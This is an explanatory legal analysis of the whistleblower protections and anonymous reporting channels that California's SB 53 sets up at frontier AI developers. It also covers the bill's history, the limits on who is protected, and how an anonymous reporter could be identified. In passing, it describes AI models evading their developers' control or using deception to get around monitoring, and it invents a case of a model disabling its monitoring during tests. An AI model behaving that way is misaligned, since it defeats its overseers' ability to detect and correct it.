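# Whistleblower protections and anonymous reporting channels at frontier AI developers under California's SB 53

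## Why did California write special whistleblower rules for AI developers?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its text concerns what AI companies must publish and report to the state. A shorter part, starting at § 1107 of the Labor Code, covers whistleblowers. It bars AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting that a model could cause a disaster or that the company is breaking the Act. It also requires the largest companies to run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

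### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests its models for catastrophic capabilities, what it does about the risks it finds, and how it secures the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments. For models it uses only internally, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the office keeps them confidential.

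Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter duties. They must publish a basic transparency report and, like large developers, report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, though the Act excuses statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of these publishing and reporting rules, but the Act sets no such penalty for smaller developers.

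SB 53 defines a *frontier developer* as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learns from broad data and can do many kinds of task. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

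A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and losses in share value.

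A *critical safety incident* is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

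Only the last of these can happen without causing harm. The Labor Code has a slightly broader list, which also includes thefts of weights that damage only property.

The Act relies on disclosure and does not forbid companies from releasing dangerous models. Disclosure is of little use if nobody can tell when a company's account of itself is false, and employees often can. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, therefore treats the whistleblower rules as a way of enforcing the rest of the statute.

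### What the existing law left out

California already had a whistleblower law, § 1102.5 of the Labor Code, that covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee can be mistaken, but must have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. Suppose a researcher found in 2024 that a new model gave real help with making a pathogen, and her employer planned to release it anyway. She might have had no illegal act to report, and therefore no protection under § 1102.5.

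On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News, which links the letter to OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, discovered shortly before. Five signatories still worked at leading AI companies, and only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name.

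The signatories asked companies, rather than lawmakers, to end agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. SB 53 later adopted some of these requests, but its anonymous channel leads only into the company itself, and the law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

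Early in the bill's development, Bullock and Arnold (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI observed in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that § 1102.5 already applied to AI companies, so a new law protecting reports of illegal acts would probably be redundant. A new law would have to add something, such as protection for reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They found precedents in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, railway law and an Illinois statute. They also argued against tying protection to breaches of company policy, since a company could then reduce its exposure by having weak policies.

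The enacted law protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. It also makes some previously legal conduct illegal, such as a developer ignoring its own published framework, so § 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports that conduct. This second change recreates a little of the incentive that Bullock and Arnold feared, because a vaguer framework is harder to breach.

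### How the text changed in the legislature

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047 of 2024, included whistleblower protections alongside mandatory safety measures, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then convened a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, in June 2025, suggested that lawmakers consider extending whistleblower protections to reports of conduct that doesn't break the law.

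SB 53 began as a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, describes a version that protected employees generally and gave all of them an anonymous channel. The bill's sponsors were the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They told the committee that a safety hazard in older industries usually breaks some regulation, whereas dangerous conduct at an AI company might be legal. They also said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for raising concerns. The committee received no timely opposition.

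In July Wiener added the publishing and reporting duties to the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, shows the whistleblower text at its broadest, when it covered contractors as well as employees. The bill was amended again on 5 September, eight days before the final vote.

| | April 2025 text | July 2025 text | Law as signed |
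|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees | Employees and contractors; for outside risk assessors, a ban on gag clauses | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What danger counts | Risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures, from one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Specific and substantial danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
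| What misconduct counts | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Breach of the bill's transparency rules | Breach of the Act |
| Who must run an anonymous channel | Every developer in scope | Every developer in scope | Only large frontier developers |

One change helped whistleblowers by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, but the others mostly reduced protections. The same committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, presents them as a response to opponents' concerns. It lists several cuts, including the removal of independent audits that would have started in 2030, a 90% reduction in the maximum penalty, and the removal of protection for contractors. It notes that this leaves red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors from outside firms unprotected. The list omits the loss of protection for most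 ordinary employees, though the new definition appears further down in the same document. The Senate had passed the earlier bill 37–0 and accepted the amended one 29–8 (Plural Policy, 2025).

### Who wanted the changes

By September the bill had many supporters, including labour unions, AI safety groups and one frontier developer, Anthropic, which listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's merits in its letter of support. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. OpenAI also opposed it, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, arguing that the federal government should set this kind of policy.

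The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, said they would oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, they objected to the whistleblower section, arguing that California's protections were already robust and that a separate standard for one industry would cause confusion. They also thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for research work, where experts may honestly disagree about what is risky.

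The complaint about subjectivity has some merit. The claim that existing law was enough does not really answer the sponsors' argument. The letter cites the general protection for reporting violations, which covers only reports of lawbreaking, and a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions, which would be a poor fit for a model that endangers people outside the workplace.

There is good evidence that AI companies lobbied over the bill's whistleblower text, but the public record does not show who asked for particular wording or cuts. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm they might suffer if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet and said that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". Encode told CalMatters that the governor's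 office had helped shape the final amendments. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson declined to name those involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener's office.

### Why critics thought the protections hollow

In December 2025 the Public Press published an investigation which concluded that the law gives a misleading impression of broad protection. Its main criticism was that the definition of who is protected leaves out thousands of junior staff, freelancers, temporary workers and board members. It said that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees and let them report any safety hazard. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, had backed an early draft and called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of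 Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, said that an employee would now need a crystal ball to know whether a danger was large enough. Luskin (2025) was somewhat less critical in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, and welcomed the secure channel and the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace.

The investigation wrongly classes reports made before any harm occurs as unprotected, apart from an accurate prediction of catastrophe. But § 1107.1(a)(1) covers an employee in a safety role who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. This holds even if nobody has been hurt and the prediction proves wrong. The mistake seems to come from the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. In the whistleblower chapter, that list defines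 which employees are protected and does not limit what they may report.

The Institute for Law & AI shares a milder form of Rosenberg's worry. It expects the casualty threshold to deter people from reporting, because the toll of a new kind of risk is so hard to calculate.

The sponsors defended the narrowing as a compromise. Gandhi said that if too many people could claim protection, more of them would use it unfairly against the companies, which had legitimate trade secrets and did not want whistleblowers to draw them into public disputes. This argument would be stronger if SB 53 protected leaks to the press, but it protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company, and California's public records law does not cover those that employees file under the Act. Wiener's own defence was that this was the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety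 practices that break no law. The precedents that Bullock and Arnold had listed in April show that the idea was older, although it was new to § 1102.5's general scheme for California employees.

### Which companies the law covers

SB 53 creates no public register of frontier developers, and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing went into a model. On 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI a large one.

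By then, Anthropic was treating itself as a large developer under the law. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, published on 19 December 2025, the company referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves" and released its framework for complying with the Act, which only large developers must have. This need not contradict the Institute's count, which was based on public information, because Anthropic knows its own computing and revenue figures.

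OpenAI and Anthropic are thus the clearest cases of developers that meet both tests. Google and Meta earn many times the revenue threshold, so the only question is whether they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. By the Institute's count, xAI has trained such a model but fell below the revenue threshold. It is therefore barred from retaliating against covered employees, but it had no duty to run the anonymous channel. That could change in any new calendar year, because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue and includes affiliates. The definitions may also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update them, taking into account whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under the law.

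## Who is protected, and for which reports?

Under § 1102.5 of the Labor Code, any employee of a frontier developer may report that the company is breaking the law. Under § 1107.1, which SB 53 added, only a smaller group called *covered employees* may also report that a model is dangerous even if the company has broken no law. Both sections require reasonable cause to believe what the report alleges.

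### Reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger

Employees of any rank can now report a developer for disregarding its own framework. According to the Institute for Law & AI, they can also report misleading statements about catastrophic risk, transparency reports that omit required information, and changes to a framework without a published justification. If the developer fails to notify the state of a critical safety incident, employees can report that failure and disclose the incident itself in doing so.

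A covered employee can do all of this, and § 1107.1 also protects her when she reports that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The table compares the California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) with § 1107.1.

| | § 1102.5: any employee | § 1107.1: covered employees only |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee may report | Violation of any law, including SB 53 | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violation of SB 53 |
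| Government recipients | Any government or law enforcement agency; any public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry | The Attorney General; a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | A superior; a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem | A superior; another *covered* employee with that authority |
| Press or public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
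| Punishing someone who *may* report | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Punishing someone who refuses to take part | Forbidden if taking part would break the law | Not mentioned |
| Punishing a whistleblower's relative | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Trade secrets | Excepted from the protection | No exception |

Some of these gaps could hurt a covered employee who has a danger to report but no violation. If her employer dismissed her because it expected her to go to the Attorney General, § 1107.1 would not clearly help, since it covers retaliation "for disclosing" information. She also has no express right to refuse work on a model she considers dangerous but lawful. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not protecting whistleblowers' relatives, who in the Bay Area often work in the same industry. This criticism is correct for reports of danger, but § 1102.5 protects relatives when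 the report concerns a violation, including a violation of SB 53.

Section 1102.5 also states that it applies whether or not reporting is part of the employee's job. Section 1107.1 lacks this phrase, although the people it covers are often paid to report risks. Nothing in Section 1107.1 excludes reports made as part of the job, so the omission probably doesn't matter, but an employer could argue that it does.

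The practical effect of § 1107.1 depends on the developer's size. At a large developer, dangerous conduct will often breach the published framework or contradict a public statement, and then any employee can report it. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so fewer dangers there will involve a violation, and protection depends more on who counts as a covered employee.

### Where a report may go

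An employee who suspects a violation can report it to any government agency, including the police and the Office of Emergency Services. For a danger that involves no violation, the only government bodies they can report to are the Attorney General and "a federal authority". The Institute for Law & AI finds it odd that a covered employee cannot report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, where companies must send their incident reports.

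Luskin asks whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The Act requires the Attorney General to report to the California legislature every year on what covered employees have disclosed, which suggests it means the state official. Reports to the US Attorney General would be protected either way, because the US Attorney General is a federal authority. The Act does not define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. Section 1102.5 protects employees who testify before a public body holding a hearing, and a congressional committee would seem to qualify, but the testimony would have to concern lawbreaking.

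Covered employees may also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September analysis that officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The Institute for Law & AI's statement that the government routes have no confidentiality requirement is therefore too strong for the hotline. The Attorney General may later pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

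Inside the company, a covered employee can warn anyone with authority over her, or a colleague who has authority to investigate and is also a covered employee. The Institute sees an advantage in requiring the colleague to be a covered employee, since the report then goes to someone who understands the risk. But an in-house lawyer or a human resources investigator may not be a covered employee, and a warning to one of them might then fall outside § 1107.1. Large developers must also offer the anonymous internal channel, and an honest belief is enough to report through it.

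Neither section mentions the press or the public, so an employee who publishes a warning has no express protection, even when harm is imminent. Luskin describes the law as protecting covered employees who "warn the public", but the list of recipients does not support this.

It is also unclear what the permitted recipients would do with a report. The Institute points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, cite a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that Koch founded to support AI insiders. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch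 do not give the number of respondents, so the sample may be small. They add that the Attorney General's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert.

### Who counts as a covered employee?

The Labor Code defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It lists no job titles, and people can reasonably disagree about how many employees the definition includes.

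The Labor Code's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised access to model weights that leads to a loss of property. Because information-security departments ordinarily work to prevent unauthorised access, the Institute for Law & AI thinks that a broad reading of the definition could cover anyone with any responsibility for information security, and so a substantial percentage of all staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members of the team who deal with catastrophic risks. The Institute leans towards a broad reading that covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but it expects that a court may have to decide.

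There are decent arguments for both a broad and a narrow reading of "covered employee." The California Legislature instructed courts to construe the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, and it gave the whistleblower chapter the wider of the Act's two lists of incidents. But the word "responsible" in the definition suggests an assigned duty rather than occasional contact with the subject. The legislature also replaced "employee" with "covered employee" in the last amendments, which would have achieved little if nearly everyone qualified.

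Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, which advises employers, does not take the narrowest reading. It describes the protected group as employees "involved in" risk assessment, safety management or incident response, which is looser than "responsible for". The broad reading seems strongest for people whose job is to protect the weights, and much weaker for an engineer who trains models and happens to notice a danger, even though that engineer may know the model better than anyone on the safety team.

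Employees have to decide whether to report before a court has settled whether they are covered. Company notices may help them judge. A developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work and sending an equivalent to remote staff, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year. An employee who receives an individual notice has some evidence that the company considers her covered, unless it sends the same notice to everyone.

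According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Labor Code protects only people whose employment contracts fall under California law. A Google DeepMind researcher employed in London under an English contract would therefore probably have neither protection.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

Both sections protect only employees, since the July text's provisions for contractors and outside risk assessors were dropped. This leaves out many people who test models. The Institute notes that frontier companies often rely on contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and sometimes for management. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* says that contractors in the AI industry often outnumber employees, though it gives no figures.

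"Contractor" is a loose word, however, and the law treats different kinds of outside worker differently:

- A self-employed contractor has no protection under either section. She could argue in court that she was really an employee. The Institute for Law & AI considers this possible for people who work full-time for one company on long contracts, and Ganz and Koch also think that a good lawyer could make the case for some contractors.
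- A worker supplied by a staffing agency is in a better position. For the purposes of § 1102.5, an "employer" includes a *client employer*, which is roughly a business that obtains its workers from a labour supplier. An AI company that punishes an agency worker for reporting lawbreaking may therefore be violating § 1102.5. SB 53 has no matching clause for reports of danger.
- An employee of an outside evaluation firm has protection against her own firm. § 1102.5 extends to reports about violations by third parties, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a guide to California employment law. Nothing in it stops the AI developer from ending its contract with the firm.

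Greenberg Traurig advises developers to check that their contractors and service providers also follow the rules, because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two companies jointly liable as employers. This suggests that a cautious company would not treat all outside workers as unprotected, but the firm's advice gives those workers no rights.

Ganz and Koch are most concerned about the evaluation firms. They think these firms are best placed to oversee models because they have fewer conflicting incentives than the developer and their staff are not risking a career there. But a nondisclosure agreement can bar an evaluator from taking an ignored warning to the developer's board or a regulator. Even without one, evaluators have a reason to keep quiet because they depend on developers for access to the models.

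### How serious must the danger be?

A report that alleges danger but no violation must concern a catastrophic risk. The definition of that term has three main requirements: the harm must meet a threshold of casualties or damage, arise from a single incident, and involve a listed model behaviour.

The Act sets a minimum amount of harm but no minimum probability. It requires the risk to be "material" but does not specify whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths would qualify. The definition of catastrophic risk includes pure property damage, but § 1107.1 requires a danger to "public health or safety". If a model could steal $2 billion from banks without hurting anyone, a company could argue that employees had no protected danger to report. The July version avoided this problem by protecting reports of any catastrophic risk.

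The Institute for Law & AI objects to all three main limits. A risk of 49 deaths falls below the threshold, whereas New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. Hundreds of deaths from one model might not count if they happened at different times and in different ways. The listed behaviours also leave out many ways a model could do harm. If a popular chatbot gave fatally wrong medical advice to hundreds of people, the deaths would not arise from a single incident, and bad advice is not on the list.

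SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Luskin compares such activity to the atomic tests in Nevada, which were lawful but still damaged people's health. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before the bill passed.

The argument for a high bar is that it should produce serious reports from knowledgeable people. The Institute partly agrees, since employees who manage these risks are likely to be the best judges of them. The trade associations that opposed the bill asked for a "brightline threshold" in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They argued that a law tied to illegal acts lets everyone see which reports it protects.

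A threshold of 50 casualties is clear only after an accident. Before one, two competent researchers could look at the same test results and reach estimates that differ by several orders of magnitude. The number therefore provides little of the certainty that the associations wanted, and a company's lawyers can dispute it. Luskin expects long and expensive litigation over phrases of this kind.

The main argument against the threshold is still the chilling effect. Luskin and the Institute both predict it, but neither offers evidence of how many employees would stay silent. Luskin also overstates the test when she says that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe that one exists. The exact figure hardly matters for an engineered pathogen or a model that nobody can shut down, because the possible toll is far above 50. It matters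 more for mid-sized disasters, such as a chemical release that might kill 20 people or 200. Still, people usually decide whether to speak up without consulting a lawyer, and an employee who reads "more than 50 people" may stay silent even though she would have won in court.

### Four invented cases

The following people all work for, or with, the same large frontier developer.

Suppose a safety researcher finds that a new model repeatedly disabled its monitoring during tests. She fears that after release it could evade the company's control, get into hospital networks and shut down equipment. She is a covered employee on almost any reading, so § 1107.1 protects her if she warns the Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager or a covered colleague who can investigate. This holds even though the company has followed its framework and broken no law, and nobody has been hurt yet. The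 weakest part of her case is the scale of the harm, because she needs reasonable grounds to think that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause the required damage while also endangering the public. She would therefore be safer if her report explained how the hospital failure could happen instead of saying only that the model evades monitoring. She would have no express protection if she sent her results to a newspaper.

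A product manager reads in the same model's transparency report that outside experts tested whether it could help with biological weapons before release, then learns from internal messages that no such test took place. He is probably not a covered employee, because his job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents. But SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and § 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. The company may not have broken the law if whoever wrote the statement believed it in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but the manager is still protected if he had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken it. He would not have this protection if the report were accurate and he simply believed that the model was too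 dangerous to release.

A self-employed red-teamer has the same evidence as the safety researcher. She is not an employee, so neither section protects her, and the company can end her contract for raising the matter. Her best legal argument would be that she works for the company full-time and is in practice an employee. If a staffing agency had supplied her, § 1102.5 might protect her, but only for reporting a violation, and there is none here. She could share her findings with the researcher, who could then make a protected report. The Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but she would be warning of a future risk, not reporting an incident. Reporting to the Office would not protect her from losing her contract either.

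A security engineer at the developer might conclude that a criminal group could use the model to attack the electricity grid and kill hundreds of people, with humans choosing the targets and approving each step. She may well be a covered employee, because her job is to prevent the theft of weights. But the attack wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk, because a cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An earlier version of the bill included models that merely "assist in a cyberattack". Section 1102.5 would protect her if the company had promised in its framework to guard against such attacks and hadn't done so, because breaking that promise would be a violation.

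The engineer's position is less clear if the criminals only choose the target and leave the model to carry out the attack. The Institute for Law & AI reads the Act as excluding any attack that a human directs, however large. But the wording allows another reading, because a person who gives one instruction and does nothing more has directed the attack but arguably not meaningfully supervised it. On that reading, § 1107.1 could protect the engineer's warning.

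## What must the anonymous internal channel do?

Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code requires every large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

Only large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The California Legislature wrote "A large frontier developer shall provide" in the paragraph on the channel and "A frontier developer shall provide" in the paragraph on notices just above it. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million can therefore lawfully have no anonymous channel. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* (2026), a guide from a legal publisher at the University of California,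 describes the duty correctly, but several law firms describe it too broadly. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert from the firm Stubbs Alderton & Markiles, lists internal reporting mechanisms among the duties of "All Frontier Developers". Greenberg Traurig and Gray and Noveroske of Boies Schiller Flexner assign the anonymous process to "employers". Earlier drafts of the bill put the duty on every developer in scope, which may explain the confusion.

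### Reports, updates and the board

A covered employee may use the channel to report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The employee needs only an honest ("good faith") belief that the danger or violation exists.

The law does not require the company to open the channel to anyone else. The Institute for Law & AI thinks all employees can most likely use it to report lawbreaking, because § 1102.5 protects reports to colleagues with authority to investigate. That section would protect an ordinary employee who used the channel, but it gives employees no right to access it, and the Institute accepts that access "remains to be seen".

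The monthly update must cover the status of the company's investigation and the actions it has taken in response. This is a low bar, since a message that the investigation continues and that the company has taken no action so far would meet it. The Act sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation, and it doesn't require the company to give reasons for its conclusions. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting such laws, Ganz and Koch (2026) recommend fixed timelines for the authorities that receive reports. They cite the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months. They also consider the expectation that nothing will happen to be the main deterrent to whistleblowing. Even a thin monthly update might help with that, and an employee who keeps receiving empty ones at least learns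 that it may be time to go to the Attorney General, which she can do without using the internal channel first.

Officers and directors must receive "the disclosures and responses" at least once a quarter. Greenberg Traurig writes that they receive summaries, but the statute does not mention summaries. A summary could protect the person who reported by leaving out details that might identify her.

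If a covered employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company has no duty to share the material with that person. Read literally, this exception does not forbid the company from sharing it anyway. The exception also covers only the quarterly sharing, so nothing in the paragraph stops an accused officer or director from supervising the investigation.

### Telling employees that the channel exists

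Every frontier developer, large or small, must give covered employees a clear notice of their rights and responsibilities under § 1107.1. It can do this in either of two ways:

- It keeps a notice on display in every workplace, makes sure that new covered employees receive an equivalent notice, and sends one periodically to those who work remotely.
- It sends each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and makes sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

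Greenberg Traurig presents these forms of notice as cumulative, but the statute requires only one, since it uses the word "either", as the National Law Review alert correctly explains. Only the yearly notice leaves a record that a particular employee received it.

The Act supplies no wording. The California Labor Commissioner's Office publishes *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model poster for the general whistleblower law. The poster took effect a year before SB 53, and a company that relied on it alone would leave out the right to report a danger that breaks no law.

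There is some evidence that notices matter. In its own survey, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) found that insiders consistently did not know their rights or how to report internally, and one felt uncomfortable even asking. AIWI suggests testing whether training works, for example by requiring that 90% of a random sample of staff correctly answer 80% of non-trivial questions about whistleblowing. SB 53 requires much less, since an employee can acknowledge a notice without reading it.

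### One report on the calendar

Suppose a large frontier developer has 40 covered employees. In its published framework, the company promises to test whether each new model can help make biological weapons. A safety researcher learns that the company released a model without this test, and she believes that the chief technology officer, who is an officer of the company, gave the order to skip it. The dates below assume that months run from the day she files.

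- **12 May:** She files an anonymous report. The company doesn't have to confirm by any particular date that it has arrived.
- **12 June:** The first update is due. The company writes that it is reviewing the test records and has not yet taken any action.
- **25 June:** The company shares the quarter's reports and responses with its officers and directors. It may leave out the chief technology officer.
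- **12 July:** The second update is due. The company writes that it has now run the missing test and is still examining why nobody ran it before release.
- **30 September:** This is the last day for the next quarterly sharing, which must include the company's later responses.

The board could legally find out much later, because the company must share reports "at least once each quarter", not within three months of receiving them. If the company had shared its second-quarter reports on 5 April and its third-quarter reports on 28 September, it would have met the requirement in both quarters, but the board would have received the researcher's report 139 days after she made it. She would have received four monthly updates before any director had to see what she wrote. Section 1107.1(e) does not require the company to withdraw the model or delay another release in the meantime.

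A report about a critical safety incident can trigger a shorter deadline, because the company must notify the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. Gray and Noveroske, in an article available on Mondaq, point out that the Act does not define "discover". A company might argue that it discovered the incident only after confirming an anonymous claim. An employee could reply that the company discovered it on reading her report, in which case the 15 days would end before her first update was due.

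### Answering someone the company cannot identify

Because the company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, the channel has to carry messages in both directions without revealing the employee's identity. An unsigned letter would keep the employee anonymous, but the company couldn't reply to it. The exception for accused officers covers wrongdoing that an employee alleges "in a disclosure or response", which suggests that the drafters expected employees to write back.

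Companies commonly solve this problem by hiring an outside firm that runs a case platform. A typical one works as follows:

1. The employee opens the firm's website and writes her report without giving a name or an email address.
2. The site gives her a case number and a password.
3. The firm passes the report to the company's investigators under the case number. It withholds technical records that could identify her, such as the internet address she used.
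4. The investigators post questions and updates in the case file. She logs in with her case number and password to read them and reply.

The platform cannot alert the whistleblower to a new message unless she gives it a contact address, so she has to remember to check for messages. If she loses her password, the company can no longer reach her. The company would probably still comply by posting its updates on the platform, although the Act doesn't cover this case.

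The platform protects only what passes through it. If the researcher files from a company laptop, monitoring software may record the visit. If she attaches an internal document, the company can check who opened or downloaded it that week, and the file may carry her name in its hidden data. Using a personal device on a home network avoids the monitoring software, but an attached document can still identify her. She also has to trust the firm, which works for the company and holds whatever records its system keeps.

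### How the content gives the reporter away

Even a perfect platform delivers the report itself, and its contents can help identify the reporter. Suppose that only five of the 40 covered employees knew about the skipped test. A random guess among the 40 would have a 2.5% chance of being right, but anyone who reads the report can narrow the guess to those five, which raises the chance to 20%. If the report mentions a remark from a meeting that only two of the five attended, the chance rises to 50%. The reporter's answers to investigators' questions can narrow the field further, and so can a colleague's memory of who raised the issue in April.

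The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies will probably be able to identify people who report, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees. Letting more employees use the channel helps hide who reported when many people know the reported fact, but if only five people know it, a channel open to 4,000 employees still leaves five suspects.

Removing names from a text does little to stop readers from identifying people by other details. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found that a commercial Microsoft Azure tool for removing personal identifiers failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. Workplace complaints differ from medical texts, but they can also contain identifying details.

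The writing may also identify its author, and language models have become good at recognising authors this way. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single texts, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. These reviews are fairly similar to a safety report, since both are technical criticism that a researcher expects to remain anonymous. Accuracy depended heavily on how much the author had published. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unknown to it. The danger is therefore greatest for researchers who write a lot in public. However, an employer can also draw up a short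 list of suspects and compare the report with years of employees' internal messages, neither of which the models had in this study.

A short list of suspects doesn't always make it easy to identify an anonymous writer. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether an older open model, Qwen2.5-72B, could pick a scientific paper's true author from five candidates in related fields, using the title and abstract. The model was right 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Human researchers scored 11%, which is below chance and too odd to be a useful baseline. With the most closely matched candidates, the model's shortlists averaged 2.78 names and included the true author 51% of the time, compared with about 56% for random shortlists of that size. Five colleagues who worked on the same test resemble this hardest case, although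 their employer would have a full report rather than an abstract.

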